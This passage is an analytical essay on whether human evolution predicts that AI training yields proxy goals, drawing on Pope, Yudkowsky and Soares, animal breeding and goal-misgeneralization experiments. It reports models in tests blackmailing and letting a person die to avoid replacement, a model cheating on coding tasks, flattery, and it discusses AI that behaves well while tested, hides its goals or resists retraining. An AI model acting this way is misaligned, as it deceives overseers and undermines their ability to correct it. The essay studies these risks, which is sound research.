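Reaching that optimum can take much longer than learning the proxy did. If one training drink in ten is the unsweetened one, gradient descent corrects the balance between the weights about 100 times more slowly than it first learned to fit the data, and if one in a thousand is, about 11,000 times more slowly. A proxy can therefore last long after the data have begun to contradict it. The same can happen in evolution if the situations that separate a proxy from fitness are rare.

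The failure to separate the proxy from the target comes from the data, not the optimiser, and would affect any process that evaluates only the model's estimates. The optimiser does partly determine which of the tied solutions the model reaches. The example therefore supports the part of the broad account that concerns overlap, but it gives no reason to expect a network to rely on its proxies as much as humans rely on theirs. Only experiments that change the optimiser or break correlations can show how far these points apply to large networks.

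The example is also about features used for prediction, and the model, like the classifier that associated snow with dogs, has no goals. For a proxy to become a goal, a system would have to make plans, and those plans would have to come to aim at the proxy. These equations don't determine whether that will happen. If it did, the consequences could be worse than a wrong estimate, because a system with sweetness as its goal could seek out artificial sweeteners, while the model has no influence over which drinks it is given.

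## The objection that evolution shaped a genome while training shapes the network itself

Lande's equation and the gradient descent step both describe changes to a list of numbers, but the lists belong to different things. Gradient descent changes the network that does the thinking. Natural selection changes genes, which only help to build something that thinks. For Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, this is the main reason why human evolution tells us roughly nothing about how hard it is to give an AI the right values. Pope's argument has three steps:

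1. Natural selection changes which genes are common.
2. Genes build a brain that can learn, along with reward circuitry, which responds to things like sugar and makes people more likely to repeat whatever led to them.
3. The brain learns from a lifetime of experience, and most of a person's values form in this way.

He allows that genes directly set up the circuits that regulate the heartbeat, and probably the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove, but he thinks they influence values only through the learner they build. In AI, the counterpart of genes is the code that engineers write to set up training, and the counterpart of the brain's pattern of connections is the network's parameters. Steven Byrnes draws up much the same table in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, using a program that learns to play Pac-Man. Byrnes's table has no separate row for evolution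 because the engineers who write the code have taken over its role.

It follows that someone who knew a person's genes and experiences in full would learn nothing more about that person's values from the history of the genes. Write S for the history of selection, G for the genome, E for the person's experiences and V for the values. Then

P(V | G, E, S) = P(V | G, E)

The objection is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. In any chain of causes, once we know the middle link completely, the earlier links tell us nothing more about the outcome. If we knew all of a network's parameters and could work out what they do, its training history would tell us nothing more about its behaviour, yet nobody concludes that training is irrelevant to behaviour. We study the history because we can't determine values directly from the genome or the parameters.

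The more serious part of the objection concerns what selection can adjust. Let g be some inherited trait of the learner, v the strength of a desire for fitness, and W fitness. The effect of g on fitness through that desire is

(∂W/∂v) × (∂v/∂g)

If no available genetic change makes people want fitness more, the second factor is zero, and selection can't strengthen that desire, however useful it would be. Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only shape the fuselage before takeoff and don't know where the airport is.

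He contrasts this with gradient descent, which he says "directly optimizes over values / cognition". That slightly overstates the case. Gradient descent adjusts parameters, and a goal is presumably a pattern spread over many of them, so a factor like ∂v/∂θ applies here too. Still, much less separates parameters from goals than separates genes from goals. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay mainly about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, which makes about 1.2 billion updates between one step of selection and the next. Gradient descent has no such stretch of learning between its steps.

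### How little a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, which gives the 750 megabytes mentioned earlier. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times as much as the genome can hold. Genes therefore can't list a brain's connections and have to rely on general rules for growth and learning. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

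However, lack of room in the genome may not be what kept humans from wanting fitness. Children learn what a grandchild is without a gene for the concept. A few genes might be enough to make people want as many grandchildren as possible, if those genes could attach reward to the concept once the child had learned it.

Alex Turner argues, in an essay on the site TurnTrout, that genes probably can't specify circuits that respond to learned concepts. For example, genes can't specify in advance a circuit that responds to thoughts of death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and may store it in a different place. They can specify circuits that respond to signals from the eye or the tongue, because those signals arrive along predictable routes. Turner also doubts that genes rely on every brain storing a concept in roughly the same place, because people born blind care about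 others too, even though their brains are organised very differently from those of sighted people.

Selection has sometimes produced a way around this problem. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother. Its genes specify when it should become strongly attached to whatever it is learning about, rather than what its mother looks like. Turner has also raised his estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events of this kind, from 3% in August 2022 to 30% in October 2024. His reason was gradient routing, a training technique that can confine some of what a network learns to a chosen region, since genes might do something similar in the brain.

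Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the genome is a bottleneck. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that selection on human ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation, while gradient descent calculates a slope for billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text. They conclude that AI will be less like humans. They extend their argument about friendship to honesty, saying that human ancestors had to act honestly before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe.

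This is a good answer to anyone who expects training to reproduce human virtues. It doesn't help the argument from human evolution much, since a less constrained process might also produce a network whose goal is the training objective itself.

The drinks example gives the advocate a better reply. Gradient descent could adjust both weights freely and still ended up relying on sweetness for 90% of the estimate, so extra capacity doesn't remove a tie. On the broad account, the small genome is a secondary difference that affects which proxy goals arise. On the narrow account, it is one of the obstacles that kept humans from wanting fitness, and training doesn't have that obstacle.

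### Whether the missing concept explains the missing desire

No early human had the concept of inclusive fitness. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* argues that this difference between evolution and AI training matters and that most of the others do not. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.) Selection could strengthen a desire for fitness only if some people wanted fitness, planned for it and carried out their plans, the plans worked, and genes affected how often all this happened. Without the concept, the process could not begin. A language model already has some understanding of kindness, for example, so training has something to strengthen.

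A commenter on the essay replies that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. The number of surviving grandchildren is a very good stand-in for fitness, so if lacking the concept of fitness had been the only obstacle, humans should have come to want grandchildren above nearly everything else. The commenter likes the prospect of a couple of grandchildren more than none, but finds the prospect of a hundred worse, and says that a liking for books shapes an ordinary day far more.

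The argument doesn't depend on one person's introspection, which is weak evidence. Many societies have prized a long line of descendants, so people certainly had the idea in historical times and probably much earlier. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or roughly 12,000 generations. In the simple model used earlier, an inherited desire that raised the number of surviving offspring by 1% would spread from one person in a thousand to half the population in about 700 generations. Unless the idea came very late, something other than its absence must have kept the desire from spreading.

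The commenter suggests several possible explanations. Working out how each friendship affects the number of one's grandchildren may have taken more thought than it was worth, or been impossible for humans. Selection may have been able only to modify older drives. Or perhaps no small genetic change would have produced this particular desire. The commenter expects most of these obstacles to have some counterpart in AI, but expects the genetic ones to be weaker there, because far fewer steps separate a network's parameters from its concepts than separate genes from human concepts. The essay's author accepts that people may have thought about grandchildren, and suggests that they never carried out their plans or that the plans didn't work. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the missing concept was the whole explanation.

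Another reply is that understanding a goal is different from having it. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that an AI doesn't have to become drunk to predict what drunk people say. Evolutionary biologists are a closer example. William Hamilton, who developed the theory of inclusive fitness in the 1960s, had three children. Nobody supposes that students who learn the theory start trying to maximise their own inclusive fitness.

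Biologists, however, learn about fitness from books long after their main desires have formed, and no reward depends on acting on that knowledge. Developers usually train a language model to predict text before they reward it for good answers, so the model already has the concepts of kindness, a grader and a reward when the rewards begin. "Thoughts About how RLHF" suggests that the later training strengthens whatever processes inside the model produced the answer. The model may have imagined what a kind person would say, or it may have worked out what would score highly, in which case training moves it towards pursuing the training objective. A concept that helps produce good results can therefore become a motive, whereas early humans had no concept of fitness that evolution could have strengthened in this way.

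Much of this debate is about kindness, which developers usually want but training doesn't measure. A model that received high ratings for kind answers and came to value kindness for its own sake would have a proxy goal in the strict sense, though one its developers would welcome. Having the relevant concepts may therefore make good proxy goals easier to produce without making proxy goals any less common.

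The missing concept remains a secondary difference on the broad account, but on the narrow account the argument depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's conjecture that networks pick up crude drives early. In a language model, those drives would have to form in the first stage of training, before the model understands much, and then survive all the prediction and reinforcement training that follows.

### Ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs

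Advocates of the analogy compare humans' move from foraging to supermarkets and contraceptives with a trained network's move into new conditions. Pope objects that nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Each person starts with a new brain and learns in modern conditions. Early and modern humans are therefore separate training runs, in his terms, and two systems trained on different data would be expected to behave differently. The distribution shift that worries engineers happens when a single trained system meets unfamiliar inputs.

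Ice cream is one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, and Pope retells it as a chain of causes. Ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured reward circuits that respond to these foods. When a modern child tastes ice cream, the circuits respond and the child becomes keener on it. Companies then compete to make foods that trigger a stronger response.

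A standard model of learning makes his point clearer. Let V be how much the child values ice cream, r the reward from eating it, and α the speed of learning. After each taste,

V → V + α(r − V)

If r is 1 and α is 0.5, V rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 over three tastes. The child learns the preference by eating ice cream and doesn't carry it over from strawberries. A network whose training has ended makes no such updates, so its response to an unfamiliar input has to come from what it learned during training.

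If this is right, ice cream illustrates a different problem from the one advocates have in mind. In the maze with red doors, the objective was to reach a door, and the agent learned to pursue something else. The child learns to want more or less what the reward circuits reward, but those rewards no longer track fitness. This is closer to the case of the chatbot that flatters users because its developers rewarded approval.

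An advocate of the analogy can reply that Pope has only moved the distribution shift to another level. On this view, the genome is a rule that turns an environment into a person. Selection adjusted that rule over thousands of generations of foraging. The same rule, hardly changed, now operates in cities, where it produces people who leave fewer descendants than they could. At this level, a single product of selection has received new inputs. Pope can answer that the AI counterpart would be engineers reusing old training code, with its old reward, on new data, and that they would expect a different network.

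Contraception is a harder case for him. US regulators approved the pill in 1960, and within five years millions of American women were taking it. Most of them had formed their desires about sex, marriage and children before the pill existed, so they were not a new training run. They used a new technology to get more of what they already wanted. They were still learning, but they hardly needed a reward from the pill itself to see what it was for. Individuals with settled goals met a new option and moved further from fitness, as advocates of the analogy fear a trained AI would move away from its training objective.

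Pope also says that two systems trained on different data will usually differ more in behaviour than a single system does when it faces both kinds of data, so analogies with evolution lead to too much pessimism. He gives no measurements, and although this may be true of behaviour in general, it needn't be true of how well the systems perform. For example, an agent trained on red doors may walk past a blue one, whereas a new agent trained on blue doors will do well.

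Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, replies differently in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. If each human is a fresh system, he argues, what it ends up wanting depends on the details of its data and training conditions. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, and he doesn't see why that should reassure anyone. Pope finds this baffling because he can't see where else a system's values could come from. Neither disproves the other, since Pope gives a reason to set evolution aside and Mowshowitz points out that this is not a reason to expect good results.

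Pope also calls the gap between fitness and human values an easily predicted consequence of the two-level process. But other animals have genes, reward circuitry and lifetime learning too, and *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* replies to Pope that evolution kept their brains mostly in line with fitness. A rat likes sweetness for its own sake, and in the wild this does it little harm. The two levels may explain why animals have proxy goals, but rapid changes in conditions are needed to explain why human behaviour has diverged so far from fitness.

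For this reason, the separate-runs objection is not critical to the existence of proxy goals on either account. It does bear on the further claim that a trained system will start to work against its objective when conditions change. It rules out some of the usual examples for that claim, such as ice cream, but not others.

### Learning within a human life as the source

Pope prefers to compare AI training with how each person learns. Both directly adjust an enormous number of connections, mostly to improve predictions, with some reinforcement from rewards. Researchers arrived at this combination for language models without trying to copy the brain, which he takes as a sign that few other methods work.

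| | Natural selection | Learning in a human life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | genes | connections in the brain | the network's parameters |
| How many | 3 billion DNA bases | about 100 trillion synapses | billions or trillions |
| How often | once a generation | throughout the day | after every batch of examples |
| Concept of the objective when goals form | none | none in infancy | present, except early in training |
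| Continues during use | yes, across generations | yes, for life | usually not |

The last row counts against Pope. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, stresses that networks have separate phases of training and use, while humans do not. He also points to the amount of data. Developers train a broadly capable model on an internet's worth of text, or trillions of words, while a person probably meets a few hundred million by adulthood. Byrnes agrees with Pope about which comparison is better, but notes that people need to keep learning even to follow a conversation, whereas a language model can answer questions with its parameters fixed.

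The analogy can also compare a language model's parameters to the genome and what the model learns during a long conversation to lifetime learning, since a model can pick up a new task from examples in the conversation without any change to its parameters. A comment on *Natural selection vs gradient descent* suggests that evolution might be the better comparison if future systems do a great deal of this kind of learning. According to Pope, the evolutionary mechanism would return only if developers created an inner learner whose own objective leaves out human values, gave it around a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. A model that learns on the job for weeks would be a step in that direction, but unlike a newborn baby, it would start with a vast knowledge of human concerns.

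Even if Pope is right about the source, people don't simply maximise reward. Most people who have never taken heroin avoid it, although they have heard how good it feels. Few parents would give up a child in exchange for a device that kept their reward circuits permanently active. Rewards helped form their attachment, but they came to value the child rather than the activity in their own brains. The learning rule explains how this could happen. A reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it, and someone who has never taken a drug has had no reward from it to strengthen the thoughts and actions that lead to taking it.

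The same seems to be true of prediction. Human brains learn to predict what the eyes are about to see, but nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions easier. Pope uses this example to argue that language models don't want to predict text, even though training has made them very good at it. In a later edit he admits he overstated the point about humans, since some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable things are. He still thinks people rarely give predictability much weight.

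This evidence helps the broad account against a critic who says that humans fail to want fitness only because selection had to work through a small genome, at a distance from the mind. The brain's reward signals change its connections without going through a genome, and people still end up with goals other than reward, so neither obstacle is necessary for proxy goals. The evidence doesn't show the same for the third obstacle, because a toddler loves its mother years before it has any concept of reward.

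Billions of people have learned values in this way, but nearly all of them have much the same kind of brain, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. We are also not certain what the brain's objective is, or whether it has just one. Moreover, natural selection shaped the human brain. Ancestors who cared only about stimulating their own reward circuits would have raised few children, so people may have inherited brains that tend to become attached to children, friends and food instead. Networks trained by gradient descent have no such history. Pope's point about the genome doesn't help him here, because knowing everything about how the human brain learns would not tell us whether a network learns in the same way.

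### What remains of the claim about mechanism

Human values diverged from fitness in two stages. Selection produced rewards that only roughly tracked fitness, and then learning produced values that only roughly track those rewards. The taste for sugar comes mostly from the first stage, while a man's love for an adopted daughter, or for the football club his father took him to see, comes much more from the second. Advocates of the mechanism reading usually don't distinguish the two stages.

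The second stage has a fairly direct counterpart in AI training. The resulting claim, which one contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* states without relying on evolution, is that a model trained with some reward will not necessarily adopt maximising that reward as its goal, or even know what the reward is. Pope goes further, and thinks that training on an objective almost never produces a system whose goal is to maximise it. Yudkowsky and Pope, his best-known critic on this subject, are therefore much closer on whether proxy goals are likely than the tone of their exchanges suggests.

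They disagree about how far such goals will stray. Pope's reply to Mowshowitz includes a thought experiment that shows why human evolution can't settle the question. In it, systems trained by reward simply learn to do what brought them reward, with no strange side effects. (Pope thinks this is false, though closer to the truth than most people on the forum LessWrong believe.) In AI training, that would be good news. In evolution, where selection fixes the rewards and each generation then learns from different experiences, the same rule would still produce modern people who behave very differently from their ancestors and care little about fitness. We would therefore see the same human behavior whether or not AI systems were going to learn anything dangerous.

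So a milder version of the mechanism claim still holds, in which reinforcement leaves a system with goals that happened to produce good results during training. Childhood supports this version better than evolution does, and makes it less frightening, since most people's values stay recognisably close to the things that once rewarded them. But childhood doesn't show which goals a network will acquire. A child praised for sharing may come to value fairness, or praise, or being the sort of person who shares. Parents can often guess which, because they were once children with much the same brain, but developers have no comparable experience.

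## The objection that developers choose the data, the reward and the number of attempts

Nobody supervised human evolution, so when early humans came to want sugar for its own sake, no one noticed or arranged a test in which people who wanted sugar would do worse than people who wanted descendants. AI developers can look for such problems and train against them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, considers this the most important difference between natural selection and machine learning (*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, 2022). He wrote the essay partly in response to Yudkowsky's list. Pope makes a similar point about ice cream in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. The ancestral environment had no ice cream, so selection could not penalise a liking for it, whereas developers can penalise unwanted behaviour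 that they observe.

Someone who raises this objection can accept that everything that gave humans proxy goals is also present in AI training, but argue that developers work against it. In Bartha's terms, developers are a counteracting cause found only in the target, so the lack of any supervisor could be a critical feature of human evolution. Whether it is depends on how well supervision works, because the causes of proxy goals may be strong enough to produce them despite what developers do.

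Selective breeding is a good test of this objection because it adds a supervisor, a person who decides which animals reproduce, and leaves most of evolution unchanged. Like natural selection, breeding works through genomes and over generations, and the animals don't know what the breeder wants.

### Breeding for friendliness

Christiano imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction. He thinks the humans they bred would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the programme carefully and continuously, he thinks it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He offers this as an impression. In the same essay, he also gives powerful AI systems a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and accepts that systems with many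 different motives could do well in training.

Nobody has tried this with humans, but in 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began trying it with foxes. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that the experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it. Only the tamest foxes bred, typically 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females in later years. The staff did not train the foxes, so any change had to come from their genes. By the tenth generation, 18% of pups belonged to an "elite" that whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters. This share rose to 35% by the twentieth generation and 70% to 80% by 1999.

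However, the foxes Belyaev started with came from farms. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces them to Canadian fur farms of the late nineteenth century, whose foxes were already unusually friendly, and explains the rapid change as selection among differences that the population already had. When Belyaev tried wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he gave up.

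It is less clear what the foxes came to want. A fox that craves attention and a fox that cares about the experimenter would do equally well in the stroking test. Trut reports that pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for the handler's favour. This looks more like a desire for attention than general goodwill, although nobody designed the test to separate the two. The foxes support Christiano's prediction about behaviour, but they also fit the broad account of proxy goals, since the breeders selected for behaviour, whatever motive produced it.

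A similar argument compares AI training to dog breeding. People have lived with dogs for more than ten thousand years, and most dogs hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked. On this view, we should judge breeding by whether dogs suit their owners, not by whether they want to leave as many puppies as possible, and by that standard it has gone well. Likewise, we should care more about whether an AI does what its developers hoped for when they chose the reward than about whether it wants the reward.

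That is a reasonable standard for judging AI, but a proxy goal remains one even if people welcome it. Dogs are also safe partly because they can do so little. A dog that hates being left alone chews the furniture, but if it were much cleverer than its owner, it might find a way to stop the owner from ever leaving.

### Hens that killed their cage mates

Laying hens that share a cage often peck one another, sometimes to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an attempt, begun in 1982, to breed this behavior out of a line of White Leghorns. Hens with the same father shared a cage, and Muir kept or rejected each family as a whole. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, because the hens survived about twice as long and laid about 30% more often while alive. Most of the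 improvement in survival came by the third generation.

The unselected hens in that experiment lived alone, so better conditions over the years might explain part of the fall in deaths. A later comparison deals with this. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper with the same main title, put three stocks of hens into both single cages and cages of twelve, with 48 units of each kind per stock. All the hens had intact beaks. One stock came from Muir's group-selected line and one from the unselected line. The third was a commercial strain. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, explain that all three had the same origin, but that the company had spent another 20 years selecting the commercial strain for the productivity of birds caged alone. They report these results:

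| Stock | Eggs per hen in single cages | Eggs per hen in 12-hen cages | Deaths by 58 weeks of age in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, selected as individuals | most | fewer than the group-selected hens | 89% |
| Selected as groups | second | most | 20% |
| Unselected | fewest | fewer than the group-selected hens | 54% |

The company had succeeded by its own measure, since its hens laid the most eggs when they lived alone. But those 20 years of breeding had also made the hens much more dangerous to one another.

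The company tested its hens in single cages, so it could not have picked hens that laid well by bullying their neighbours. Their aggression must have increased by chance, or because some of the same genes affect both laying and aggression, and the test could not detect it. The company also could not have safely guessed whether aggression would rise or fall. According to *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production*, selecting hens for more eggs has made them more aggressive, but selecting young poultry for body weight has made them less so.

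The hens' pecking is only loosely analogous to the human taste for sugar. That taste helped early humans survive, whereas pecking did not increase egg production in hens caged alone. The company also chose a poor objective, because it measured hens alone when farmers would keep them together. The hens are therefore good evidence of how supervision can fail, but weaker evidence that selection produces goals that differ from its objective.

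Changing the test can correct the problem. Let d be the effect of a bird's genes on its own output, s their effect on the output of each cage mate, and n the number of birds in the cage. The bird's total contribution is then

d + (n − 1)s

Suppose a hen's genes add 10 eggs to her own total but reduce the total of each of her eight cage mates by 2. Tested alone, she scores +10, but her net contribution to the shared cage is 10 − 16 = −6. Selecting whole families takes account of both effects.

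In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) selected two lines of Japanese quail for weight at 43 days, in cages of 16. In one line all the birds in a cage had the same father, and in the other no two did. Only this differed between the lines; feed, crowding and the method of scoring were the same. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding cycle among birds caged with relatives, but by only 0.13 grams among the others, which was too little to distinguish from no change. Of the birds caged with relatives, 6.6% died, compared with 8.5% of those caged with non-relatives. When cage mates are related, a quail with genes that harm the others tends to have cage mates that share those genes and harm it too, so it grows less and is not chosen to breed.

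This strongly supports the idea that choosing the environment matters. The researchers kept the same target but got very different animals by choosing which ones lived together, and nothing in human evolution corresponds to that choice. Commercial breeders learned a similar lesson after a failure that anyone could see by opening the cage. They now place families of hens on different farms and in different types of housing, and measure many traits at once, as WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* describes.

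### When supervision can separate a goal from its proxies

In the earlier example of the sweet drinks, adding an unsweetened drink to the training data was enough to remove the tie between calories and sweetness. This worked because the two features had different values for that drink and the drink was labeled with the right answer. Supervision in general depends on both conditions.

Suppose developers intend one goal and a network could instead acquire some proxy for it. In a fraction q of the training cases, the two call for different actions. In those cases the graders reward the intended action with probability p and the proxy's action otherwise. If each rewarded action earns 1, pursuing the intended goal earns more than pursuing the proxy by an average of

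q[p − (1 − p)] = q(2p − 1)

With q = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the advantage is 0.008 per case, which is small but could add up over a long training run. If q is zero, there is no advantage, however many cases the developers add. If q is 0.01 but p is 0.4, the advantage is −0.002 and further training favours the proxy, which is roughly what happens when people give higher ratings to answers that flatter them.

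Developers do not have to think of every proxy in advance. A large and varied collection of data will separate many goals that nobody had considered, just as the quail experiment selected against harmful birds without anyone identifying the genes. Selection is harder when the graders cannot see the difference. For example, orange camouflages tigers well because the deer they hunt cannot tell orange from green, so selection by deer could not have made tigers green. Networks tend to learn simple patterns, so the goals they develop where graders cannot see the difference need not be bizarre, but a simple goal can still be the wrong one.

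Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modelled what happens when developers repeatedly build on the models that score best in imperfect tests. Each simulated model has a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a test score and a true value. A deceptive belief scores well but does harm. If scores and values follow normal distributions centred on zero with correlation ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

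1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

This is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. With an unrelated test, selection raised the share to about 35%.

Eicher then tried several remedies in a more complicated version of the simulation. On its own, rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value. Improving the evaluators' ability to recognise harm reduced deception but also lowered the models' test scores. Only a combination of the two, with random variation between generations, reduced deception and raised true value without lowering test scores. Since the beliefs are just pairs of numbers, we can't infer from the simulation how common deception is in real networks. But it does illustrate why continually changing the tests is not enough if the people who mark them cannot recognise a bad answer.

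Developers' choice of data and rewards therefore removes a critical feature of the human case only for proxies that diverge from the objective in some training cases, and only if graders score those cases correctly. For any other proxy, it is a secondary difference. Developers' choices still influence which proxy goals arise, as breeders' choices did with the foxes, but they are no reason to expect that training will produce none.

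### Learning from human writing

Belyaev's foxes already varied in friendliness before he began breeding them. Developers of language models have a comparable advantage, because a model can already produce much of what a kind or honest person would say after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from human writing.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say critics accuse their work of endangering the world, so they have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the book, expect AI systems to have alien drives that overlap only partly with being helpful. The book's online supplement lists cases that they think fit this: in tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail, and several models chose to let a person die to avoid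 being replaced; Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks; Grok praised Hitler; an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering; and some users became delusional after long conversations with chatbots.

Barnett and his co-authors reply that all of this behaviour is human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare, and conclude that the list fits a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

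They are right that these cases are poor evidence for alien drives, but human drives are the standard example of proxy goals. A model that learned to want approval by imitating people who want it would still be pursuing something other than its training objective, though it would have acquired that desire by a different mechanism from the one that gave it to humans. Pretraining on human writing is therefore a reason to expect more familiar proxy goals, and not to treat every humanlike failure as a repetition of evolution. Such pretraining is a secondary difference on the broad account but matters more on the narrow one, where the missing concept of fitness was an obstacle.

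Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI's friendliness weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it until it acted that way. Barnett and colleagues object that one could be equally suspicious of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people who bake. They have brains like ours, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We know much less about trained networks. But Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss friendliness as imitation and then treat blackmail as evidence of a network's real goals, since human writing contains plenty of blackmail too. The most informative behaviour would be something that training discouraged and that human writing does not readily explain, but little on their list clearly meets both conditions.

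Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the strange behavior of models when users give them jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. Mechanize replies that nobody will choose a superintelligence's inputs to make it misbehave. But an agent can also choose unusual inputs for itself, without an adversary. People made ice cream because they liked it, and a capable AI that liked some unusual input might likewise seek more of it.

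### Failures that developers can see and survive

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, finding out what goes wrong and improving the next version. Barnett and colleagues note that cars and planes became safer this way, and they say that language models did too. In their account, OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed them, not because of any single solution to the problem of AI goals.

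Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. Once it could do both, whatever developers have learned has to work "on the first try". They don't think slow progress would help much. They compare it to raising hostile dragons as slaves, which would end the same way whether the dragons took one year or a hundred to grow up.

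The Mechanize essay denies that there is such a sharp line. Microsoft could not easily take over the world, but nobody could easily shut it down either, and AI systems will probably pass through many intermediate levels of power. The hen case shows how useful intermediate steps can be. If the company had put two hens in a cage, and then three, it would have discovered the problem long before its customers put twelve together. But an AI that understood it was being tested might, unlike the hens, have a reason to behave well until it had more power. Good results from weaker systems would then be less informative about stronger ones.

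Christiano takes a position between the two. He agrees that people must get it right on the first critical attempt, but thinks they can learn some things beforehand, for instance by studying deception in weaker systems. He also sees no need for one drastic jump from low intelligence to high, because developers will probably keep training their systems as abilities grow. He worries that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving the underlying problem, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. Egg producers were in a similar position. Muir and colleagues note that commercial farms trimmed beaks and dimmed the lights to limit pecking, which let them keep using hens that would otherwise have killed one another.

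Natural selection had no time to respond to contraception, but developers can respond to a failure within weeks. For systems that cannot resist correction, repeated attempts are therefore a counteracting cause. They remove a critical feature of the human case when developers can see the failure and the new training addresses the goal behind it. If developers suppress only the behaviour, as farmers did by trimming beaks, the goal may remain.

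Having many attempts may not help developers with systems that could hide their goals or prevent retraining. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about such systems, but human evolution is not evidence that they are, just as it is not evidence for deceptive alignment. That part of their case has to rest on what a powerful AI could do and why it would do it.

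## Experiments and field reports on trained networks

Researchers can retrain a neural network repeatedly with one feature changed, which is impossible with human evolution. Several groups have done this to test individual steps in the causal process behind proxy goals.

### Agents trained where two goals coincide

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, which makes actions that led to reward more likely. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

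The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see coins would have, so it had probably learned a mixture of the two goals.

Putting the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and more such levels reduced it further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) put the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and agents trained this way could find coins anywhere. The CoinRun result is encouraging compared with the example of the sweet drinks, where rare exceptions took a very long time to correct a proxy.

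The results from a second game were less encouraging. A mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze, and kept heading there when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese in a progressively larger region around the corner during training. The mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then a poor guide to the cheese's location. The two games are similar, but the agents needed very different amounts of contrary evidence, and nobody has a rule for predicting how much an agent will need in a new task.

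In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers tested the agent with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference for colour must have come from some built-in tendency of the network.

The closest parallel to the human taste for sugar comes from an agent trained on a game with keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. Keys were valuable because they were scarce, as calories once were for humans. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. Collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward.

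Some of these agents may not have goals. Langosco and colleagues treat an agent as goal-directed if its path is easier to explain as maximising some reward than as following an arbitrary fixed rule, but they could calculate this only for a very small grid world. The CoinRun agent's tendency to move right could be a habit, much like the beetles' response to a brown shine. Its network also has two parts, one that chooses actions and one that predicts future reward, and they learned different proxies, so such a network may have no single goal.

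These experiments, like learning in childhood, show that a system can acquire a proxy without a small genome or indirect control. They don't test the role of the missing concept, because the agents began with no concept of a coin or a reward. Language models are a better test of that.

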